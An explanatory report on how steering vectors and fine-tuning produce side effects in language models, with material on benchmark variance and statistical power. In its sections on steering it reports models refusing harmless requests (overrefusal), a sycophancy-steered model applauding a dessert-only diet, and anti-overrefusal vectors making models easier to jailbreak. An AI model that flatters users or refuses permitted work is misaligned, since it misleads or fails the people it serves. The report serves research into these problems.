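# Side effects of steering and fine-tuning on reasoning, agentic task performance and demographic bias in language models

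## Steering, fine-tuning and what counts as a side effect

Developers can change how a language model behaves by writing new instructions into its prompt or by intervening in the model itself, mainly through steering or fine-tuning. Steering changes the numbers a model computes while it runs, but not its stored parameters, called weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further. Both methods aim at a target behaviour, such as a friendlier tone or fewer refusals, but they can also cause unintended changes in abilities and biases, which researchers call side effects. Most of the direct evidence about side effects comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and may not apply to the largest systems.

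In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, towards being funny. They used Auto Steer, a tool by the company Goodfire that turns a plain-language request into edits to a model's internal state. They then tested the model on 171 questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects. The model got 64.1% right without steering and 32.2% when steered to be humorous. An automated grader rated the coherence of its steered answers 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over all 14 styles tested, accuracy was 46.3% with steering and 66.2% when the prompt asked for the style instead. Part of the loss from steering may have little to do with knowledge, because the researchers marked a response wrong whenever it lacked a properly tagged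 answer, and incoherent responses often lacked one.

MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning. To test tool use, researchers often use GAIA, whose questions require an AI assistant to take several steps, such as searching the web, reading a file and calculating. For demographic bias, they use BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), whose questions about people from different social groups test whether a model's answers lean towards stereotypes.

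### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 48 in Gemma-3-12B. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running total for each token, called the residual stream, that passes through the model's layers. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its output back. At any point, the total is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

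Layers pass information to one another by adding vectors to the residual stream, and steering adds one more. The added vector stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a single addition in the middle of the stack reaches every layer above.

### Building a steering vector

Which vector to add? In the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the researcher starts from a behaviour, say sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. The raw material is a set of multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Each question yields two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one chosen layer at the position of that letter, averages them within each group and subtracts:

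v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation with its opposite)

While the model generates text, the researcher adds the result to the stream at a chosen layer:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, with a negative α steering in the opposite direction. Llama 2 7B Chat applauded a user's plan to eat only dessert when α was 2, and declined to recommend the diet when α was −2. Building a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. The choice of layer matters a good deal. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that the effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They also had to cap α because larger values made the writing worse.

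Pairing prompts that differ in one letter cancels whatever the two prompts share. When the groups differ in other ways, those differences also end up in the vector v. If a researcher contrasts jokes with serious answers, and the jokes are also longer and vaguer, then v partly represents length and vagueness.

The value of α means little outside the study that reports it, because studies apply the steering vector differently. A strength of 2 may have a mild effect in one experiment and do severe damage in another. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only at positions after the user's prompt. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, add it at every position, including the prompt, and rescale it so that strengths are comparable between layers.

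A sparse autoencoder can supply the direction instead. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its first half expands each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, while a penalty in training keeps nearly all of them at zero. Its second half rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature:

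h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, f₁ the current value of the first feature and d₁ its direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, yet on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it, and its direction then serves as a ready-made steering vector.

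Templeton and colleagues steered by "clamping", or holding a feature at a chosen value c regardless of the text. This adds (c − f)d to the activation, which is the same operation as before except that its strength varies from token to token. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Auto Steer combines the two approaches. It generates contrasting examples, picks the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them and sets several of those features at once.

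### What each kind of fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning pairs prompts with well-made responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. According to *WildTrace* (2026), the model learns by imitation, mainly picking up the format and style that developers want. It can also pick up the length, tone and mistakes of its examples, even if the developer chose them for other qualities.

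LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters trained in any kind of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, A and B, so that a layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that developers merge the correction into W after training. The correction then acts on every input, whether or not the input is related to the training data.

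Preference training uses comparisons between responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank several responses to a prompt and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. The developers then adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the result close to the starting model, which helps limit side effects. Direct preference optimization (DPO), described in *Large Language Models* (2026), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. Both methods change which of its possible responses a model favours, and both pass on the judges' preferences, including ones the judges would not defend.

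Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not require subjective judgments of quality. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Training can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, a limit stressed in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training.

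Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The last stage used about 105,000 prompts and, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), no penalty for drifting from the starting model. A chat model used as the baseline in a steering experiment, meaning the model without steering, has usually been through several rounds of fine-tuning already, so comparing the steered model with it cannot reveal the side effects of those rounds.

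### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change, good or bad, that an intervention causes in something other than the target behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure side effects by giving the steered and unsteered models the same prompts and taking the difference between their scores.

The definition of a side effect should include improvements because they are common. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of how steering for one safety property affects others, breaks down 990 off-target comparisons, of which 515 showed harm, 343 showed a benefit and 132 showed no change. The harmful changes tended to be much larger. When the researchers squared each change to give larger ones more weight, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total.

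Some researchers define "side effect" more narrowly. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, studied style instructions in prompts and counted a shift as a side effect only if it was statistically significant and went against what the similarity of the two style words would suggest. In a typical case, asking for "friendly" replies in everyday conversation made them less "professional" in six of eight models. This definition is good at picking out surprising effects, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because predictable losses of accuracy matter to that decision too.

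Failure to produce the target behaviour is a separate problem from side effects. Ong and colleagues tried to build steering vectors for 67 behaviours in three open models, and only 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model, reliably changed the target behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) uses a term from earlier work, "anti-steerable", for concepts whose vectors produce the opposite of the intended effect. A vector can fail to produce its target behaviour and still have harmful side effects, so an evaluation needs a separate score for each.

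An intended trade-off is a loss that is part of the developer's aim. Suppose a company trains a model to decline questions about synthesising toxins, and the model then scores lower on a toxicology exam because it declines those questions. The lower score is an intended trade-off. If the model also starts to decline questions about table salt, that is a side effect. A loss that the developer expects but does not aim for is still a side effect, as when a developer steers a model towards humour despite expecting its exam scores to fall.

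Chance variation between runs can look like a gain or a loss. Sprejer and colleagues ran their unsteered model once for each of the 14 styles. The style plays no part in that condition, so these runs were in effect repeats. They averaged 64.1%, but the run paired with the "educational" style scored 66.1%. Steering towards "concise and direct" gave 60.8%, which is 3.3 percentage points below the unsteered average. Since an unsteered run can differ from that average by 2 points, the drop is weak evidence of a side effect. The 32-point drop for humour is far too large to be explained by chance variation.

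### Near and far from the target

Side effects also differ in how closely they relate to the target property, and the closely related ones are easier to miss. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish efficacy (whether steering changes the target property) from specificity (whether it changes only that property), and then divide specificity further. Their main example is overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

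A steering vector against overrefusal has *general specificity* if the model stays fluent and keeps its scores on unrelated tests. Goyal and Daumé used MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems for these tests. The vector has *control specificity* if the model still refuses harmful requests, a behaviour closely related to the target. It has *robust specificity* if the model still refuses those requests when conditions change, in this case when they come with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

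On models of up to 8 billion parameters, the steering methods Goyal and Daumé tested reduced overrefusal and largely preserved both general abilities and refusal of plainly harmful requests. All of them also made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Someone who had checked only MMLU and a list of harmful requests would have judged these vectors safe. Most earlier work had checked even less. Of the twelve methods and benchmarks in Goyal and Daumé's survey, only two included a test of control specificity, and none included a test of robust specificity.

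Whether a test counts as near or far depends on the target. BBQ is a far test for a humour vector, but its questions about race or age are very near tests for a vector meant to reduce gender stereotypes.

### A hard case: the concise model

Suppose a developer steers a model to be concise, and its mathematics score falls because it no longer writes out its working. Written steps help on long problems because the model can build each step on the previous ones. One could argue that the developer asked for less working, and that the lower score is therefore part of the target behaviour.

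That argument confuses the target behaviour with its consequences. The developer asked for shorter working, not for more wrong answers, so the extra errors are a side effect even though they result from that change. They would be part of the target if the developer had wanted instant answers and had included the extra errors in the aim. It is therefore important to state the target before measuring anything, because it is easy to redefine it afterwards to fit the results.

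The cause of the loss still matters for repairing it. To investigate, a researcher can stop the *unsteered* model from writing out any working. If its score falls as far as the steered model's did, steering probably left the underlying ability intact and only kept the model from writing out its reasoning. Letting it reason in a hidden draft may then restore the score. If the steered model does worse even with room to reason, the vector has disturbed something else. Both could happen at once, since the strongest pattern Ong and colleagues found among side effects runs from terse to elaborate, with explanations becoming less deep as concision rises.

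### Why behaviours move together

Suppose a direction u in the activations corresponds to some behaviour other than the target. The amount of that behaviour in an activation h is roughly the product u·h. After steering it becomes

u·h' = u·h + α(u·v)

The last term vanishes only if u and v are perpendicular, and not every pair of directions can be. A space has no more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, and the residual stream of a large model has at most some tens of thousands of dimensions. Templeton and colleagues found millions of active features in one layer. The hypothesis behind their work is that models fit so many in by making the directions *almost* perpendicular. If so, every steering vector slightly affects other behaviours, and this effect grows in proportion to α. Later layers also transform whatever they receive, so overlap does not fully explain side effects.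 Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

Fine-tuning a model for a warmer tone adjusts the same matrices that it uses for contract law and arithmetic, so the effects spread beyond tone. In LoRA, the correction BAx is zero only for inputs x that the two small matrices A and B map to zero, and training on examples of tone does nothing to ensure that inputs about law are among them. Developers can discourage these side effects by penalising drift or by mixing other material into the training data. *Large Language Models* reports that in early work on RLHF, mixing in some of the original pretraining updates reduced the drops in performance on standard benchmarks but did not eliminate them.

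## Run-to-run variance and how many runs a comparison needs

A side effect is visible only if it is larger than the chance variation between runs. The number of repetitions a comparison needs depends on the source of that variation, because repeating a test changes some things and keeps others fixed.

### Sources of variation

| Source of variation | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Other questions of the same kind, or an estimate from the scores on individual questions |
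| Random sampling of tokens | Another run of the same model on the same questions |
| Non-deterministic computation | Another run at temperature 0 |
| Changing tools and web pages | Runs of the same agent on different days |
| The scoring model | A second grading of the same saved answers |
| Training seed and data order | Another round of fine-tuning from the same starting model |

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and a model would score a little higher or lower on a different sample of the same kind. Repeating the test doesn't measure this variation, since every run uses the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it data noise, and calls the variation among a model's answers to one question prediction noise.

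Prediction noise comes mainly from sampling, in which the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it should always take the most probable token, but in practice its answers still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests a server handles at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these rounding differences can change which one ranks first.

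Agents that search the web also depend on pages and search results that change. If a researcher tests the baseline in March and the steered model in May, steering is not the only difference between the two tests. Researchers can avoid this problem by alternating between the two models on the same days or by using a private copy of the environment. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs 23 business applications locally, locks their versions and restores the same starting state before every task. Server speed can also affect results. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could have lowered the scores. Commercial providers may also update a model without notice, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends pinning the model version or recording that the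 provider offers no way to do so.

Many benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answers. Grading the same saved answers twice shows how often the grades change, but it does not reveal a consistent bias. A grader that always marks down joking answers can give the same grades both times and still make a humour vector look more harmful than it is.

Fine-tuning also varies from one training run to the next. The random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, determines the initial values of any new parameters and the order of the training examples. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds therefore produce different weights. Testing one fine-tuned model a hundred times doesn't measure this variation, because every test uses the same weights. The closest equivalent for steering is the choice of contrasting examples used to build the vector, and a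 researcher can check its influence by rebuilding the vector from different examples.

### Ten runs of the same coding agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between runs when nothing about the agent changes. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects, where the agent must repair the code and automated tests check the repair. They tested three open models of 32 to 123 billion parameters, each with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and return the results) and at two temperatures. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories, which are complete records of what the agent wrote and what its tools returned.

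The table gives the average percentage of problems solved, followed by the standard deviation between runs, which is roughly how far a single run typically falls from the average.

| Model | nano-agent, usual temperature | nano-agent, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym, usual temperature | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
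| Devstral-2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A single run of Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym at its usual temperature could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. A change of 2 or 3 points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that an intervention had an effect.

At temperature 0, the standard deviation across runs stayed the same or rose in all six pairs of model and scaffold. The solve rate of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for programming, also fell by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results may test a weaker agent whose results still vary.

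The trajectories diverged early, usually within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in the wording of the next thought. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task. An agent builds each step on everything before it, so a small change in wording can lead to a different strategy.

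Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than the total score does. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so it would solve about 37% of tasks in some attempts but not others. If a researcher compares one baseline run with one steered run, steering will seem to cause many failures, some of which would also have occurred in a second baseline run.

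### Eight runs on GAIA

GAIA has fewer questions than SWE-bench Verified, so its scores can vary more by chance. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to search the web and manage its own notes. They tested it eight times on the 103 text-only questions among the 165 in GAIA's validation set. It averaged 41.6% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and single runs ranged from 36.9% to 47.6%.

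Results were much noisier on the hardest questions, called Level 3. There are only 12 of them, so each is worth 8.3 points. The model averaged 15.6% with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, and got between one and four questions right. After further training with reinforcement learning, it averaged 19.8% with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Zhu and colleagues describe their Level 3 figures as directional evidence.

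Reinforcement learning raised the overall average from 41.6% to 42.8%. With eight runs of each model, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 1.9, which is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning made the agent more stable. The variances differ by a factor of 3.4, and with eight runs of each model, that factor would have to reach about 5 to be significant at the 5% level. All these figures come from repeated tests of the same two trained models, so they don't include variation between training runs.

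### Training the same model again

Scores can vary more between training runs than between repeated tests of one trained model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares the two directly, though in a vision-language model, using short input vectors trained to help it find objects in pictures. The standard deviation was at most 5% of the score across repeated tests of one trained version, but 12 to 43% on the same datasets when training was repeated with new seeds.

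In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 36 billion parameters of which about 4 billion are active for any one token, to reason in Greek. They trained it three times with LoRA, changing only the seed, and tested each version at temperature 0 on the same 1,000 questions. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were all smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest of these scores.

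The weak version omitted the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. Yet all three versions, each from a separate training run, scored 1.00 on the target behaviour, measured by how much of their reasoning was in Greek. A developer who trained once and checked only the target behaviour could have released the weak version without noticing these side effects.

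Seeds do not always matter this much, and the variance measured on one model and benchmark does not carry over to another. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three training runs of one method differed by only 0.2 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while four runs of another method had a standard deviation of 1.6. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances over five seeds equivalent to standard deviations ranging from about 0.3 points on one language task to more than 4 on another. It suggests that larger datasets or simpler decisions may explain the stable results.

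Safety and bias scores also vary between seeds. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, with the same data and settings. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the starting model's level in every case, so the seed affected the size of the side effect but not its direction. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. The bias scores fluctuated slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did. Most of these biases are not demographic, so the result is only weak evidence about seed variance on tests like BBQ.

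An ordinary significance test does not account for variation between training seeds. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed and found significant differences within pairs more often than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark. A researcher could therefore correctly conclude that a fine-tuned model scores below its baseline and still be wrong about the training recipe, because another seed might have given a different result.

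Researchers who can do only a few training runs have partial substitutes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order separately in a small model, and either one alone produced most of the variation that both produced together. Changing only the data order may be enough when the initial weights are hard to change. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single training run. This takes much less compute than repeating the run, but all of those checkpoints share a seed.

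### The standard error of a score

The standard error estimates how far a score would typically lie from the model's true ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of q questions correctly, and each answer is simply right or wrong, then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/q)

In the humour experiment by Sprejer and colleagues, the unsteered model scored 64.1% on 171 MMLU questions. The standard error for a single run is 3.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, runs from about 57% to 71%. Repeated runs of that model varied much less than this because they all used the same 171 questions.

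To see what repetition can achieve, split the variance of the answers into two parts. Let σ_b² be the variance between questions, which exists because some are harder than others, and σ_w² the variance within a question, which exists because the model does not always answer it the same way. With n runs,

SE² = (σ_b² + σ_w²/n)/q

More runs shrink only the second term. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

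For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, a researcher can remove the second term by reading the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. This works well for testing knowledge, but it can miss side effects that appear only when the model writes. For example, a steered model may give the correct letter a high probability and then write an answer that nobody can parse.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, a model at temperature 0 always answers correctly if its probability of being right was above one half, and always incorrectly if it was below. This eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between them.

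The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. In a reading test, several questions often share a passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with thousands of questions on 588 passages. The same problem arises in bias tests that fill the same sentence template with many names.

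### Comparing two models on the same questions

A steered model and its baseline usually find the same questions hard. A paired comparison takes the difference on each question first and then averages, which removes the difficulty that the two models share. The standard error of the difference becomes

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Without pairing, the last term is missing.

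Suppose a model answers 325 of 500 questions correctly without steering and 305 with it, a drop of 4 points. If a researcher treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, and the drop is not significant. Now suppose that 40 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. The other 440 questions provide no evidence of a difference. Counting only the 60 that changed gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the same drop is now significant. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing agents, uses only the changed answers.

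Some of the 40 newly wrong answers are due to chance rather than steering, since two runs of the unsteered model would also disagree on some questions. Comparing two unsteered runs shows how many changes to expect from chance.

Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models need to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Either pairing the results or averaging over many answers per problem lowers this to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes the effect of shared problem difficulty and averaging removes much of the remaining noise.

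Averaging over repeated runs helps most when the models being compared are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare models trained from the same starting point, and found that the choice of questions contributed only about a sixth as much to the standard error as the variation in answers. A mildly steered model is also closely related to its baseline, so averaging should help there too. It would help less if strong steering ruined some kinds of answer but not others.

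### How many runs per arm

Suppose a comparison has two arms, such as runs with steering and runs without it, and each arm has n runs. If the standard deviation between runs is σ in both arms, each arm's mean has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors. If the true difference δ sat exactly at that threshold, the experiment would miss it half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

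δ = (1.96 + 0.84)·σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With the GAIA figure of σ = 3.5, detecting a 5-point change takes 2 × 7.84 × 12.25/25 = 7.7 runs per arm, which rounds up to 8. Detecting a 3-point change takes 22. Because the formula divides by δ², halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point change | 3-point change | 2-point change |
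|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (median on SWE-bench Verified) | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3.5 (Qwen3-8B on GAIA) | 8 | 22 | 49 |
| 4.4 (Greek fine-tuning, new seed each time) | 13 | 34 | 76 |

These numbers are slightly too low. The formula assumes the researcher already knows σ, and estimating it from the same runs takes about one more run per arm in the GAIA examples. A study that tests many benchmarks also needs a stricter threshold than 5%.

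The larger problem is that a few runs give only a rough estimate of σ. With eight runs and a standard deviation of 3.5, the 95% interval for the true value is about 2.3 to 7.1, so detecting a 5-point change could take anywhere from 4 to 32 runs. Wang recommends a more precise estimate, calculated by measuring how much the answers to each question vary, averaging that over all questions and dividing by the number of questions. This assumes that random variation is independent across questions. That holds for token sampling, but a bad training seed or a server failure can affect many questions at once.

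In the last row of the table, each "run" is a new round of training, not a repeat test of the same model. The row applies when both arms involve training, as in a comparison of two recipes or of a recipe with harmless training data. If one arm is the untouched starting model, it has no training variation, and the researcher can measure its score precisely by repeating the test. The factor of 2 then disappears, and detecting a 5-point change takes about 7 training runs instead of 13. Kirouane and Petrocheilos required a 90% chance of detection and calculated that they would need 11 training runs per recipe for their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, both of which exceeded their resources.

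### When more runs cannot replace more questions

The formula for n only covers whether the intervention changed the score on these particular tasks. Researchers usually want to make a claim about tasks in general, and the number of questions limits how precise that claim can be.

Mustahsan and colleagues gave all 165 GAIA validation questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times each. GPT-5 averaged 44.2% on the 26 Level 3 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.1% to 60.4%. Its 1,664 answers to these questions are not independent, because they concern only 26 questions. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval to 2.4 points on either side. By the study's variance figures, going from one run to 64 reduced the standard error only from about 10 points to about 8.

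The study's main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions:

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that the model tends to get the same questions right in every run. GPT-5's ICC was 0.77 on Level 1, 0.75 on Level 2 and 0.63 on Level 3. GPT-4o's values were 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30.

Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise in ICC on Level 3, from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5, as an improvement in consistency. But their figures imply that GPT-5's results on a given question varied more, with a variance within questions of about 0.09, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed almost every time, solving only 6.6% of Level 3 questions. Its ICC was low mainly because its success rate hardly differed between questions.

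Studies of side effects should report the variance within questions alongside the ICC, because the ICC alone can mislead. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%. GPT-5 had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74), and in this case its variance within questions was also higher. An intervention could similarly make answers less consistent without changing average accuracy.

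In a comparison between two arms, the precision gained from more runs is limited by how much the intervention's effect varies across questions. Let ω² be the variance, across questions, of the true change in the model's chance of success. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error of the average change over q questions is ω/√q. If steering lowers the chance of success by 5 points on every question, ω is zero and a small benchmark is enough. If it sharply lowers success on arithmetic but doesn't affect history, the average depends heavily on how many arithmetic questions the benchmark contains.

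In Miller's example, with ω² = 1/9 and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6. With the same ω², even unlimited runs could not reliably detect a general change smaller than about 9 points on the 103 text-only GAIA questions, or 27 points on the 12 Level 3 questions.

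A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore add questions before adding runs. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 400 answers spread over 100 questions can give a standard error 68% lower than 400 answers to 10 questions. Adding questions is easy with MMLU, which has thousands. GAIA has far fewer, and once they are all in use, repeated runs are the only way to gain precision. Repeated runs are also enough for a company that only needs to know how well its agent performs a fixed list of tasks.

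## What steering does to knowledge and reasoning scores

Published estimates of how much steering lowers MMLU scores range from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points. The studies differ in how strongly they steer, which direction they add, how they read the model's answers, and how closely the target behaviour relates to the skills being tested, and these differences could explain the range.

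### An early test that found little change

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues checked whether their steering vectors for sycophancy and six other behaviours affected MMLU scores. They drew ten questions from each of the 57 subjects and cut each question down to two options. They recorded the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the correct letter, rather than having it write an answer. The average was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 at steering strengths of 1 and −1. They concluded that steering had no significant effect.

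That conclusion was a little too favourable. A model that guesses between two letters averages 0.5, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of its margin over guessing. With 570 questions, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.03, so the fall is roughly two standard errors. One such result among 14 could be chance, but subtracting the vector also lowered the score for six of the seven behaviours. However, a lower probability doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, because the model may still have preferred the correct letter with less confidence.

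### Larger losses when the model writes out its reasoning

Sprejer and colleagues had their models reason in writing before choosing among MMLU's usual four options. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and averaged the results over the same 14 styles.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without steering | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy with a style prompt | 66.2% | 86.9% |
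| Accuracy with steering | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy with steering and a style prompt | 52.9% | 79.0% |
| Coherence without steering (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.95 |
| Coherence with steering (1 to 5) | 2.24 | 3.89 |

The study's headline figures compare steering with prompting. The smaller model (8B) scored 46% with steering and 66% with prompting, and the larger one scored 73% and 87%. Compared with the unsteered baseline, steering lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. The larger model lost less on average, but steering it to be "motivational" cut its accuracy to 36.3%, a bigger drop than the smaller model's fall from 66.1% to 24.7% when steered to be "educational".

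Results for a single style are much less precise than the averages. If accuracy is 64% without steering and 50% with it, an unpaired comparison on 171 questions has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/171 + 0.50 × 0.50/171) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points either way. The 8B model's losses for "humorous" and "educational" lie far outside that margin. Its losses for "concise", "diplomatic" and "persuasive" were only about 3 points, which is compatible with anything from a 7-point gain to a 13-point loss. The experiment therefore shows that some styles are very costly, but it cannot show that the others are safe. Without pairing the answers, it would take about 2,000 questions to bring the margin down to 3 points.

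### Small losses from moral-concept vectors

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a sample of that size. They built steering vectors for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) from short scenarios about each. To make steering strengths comparable between models, they used a ratio, ρ, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation vector at the same layer.

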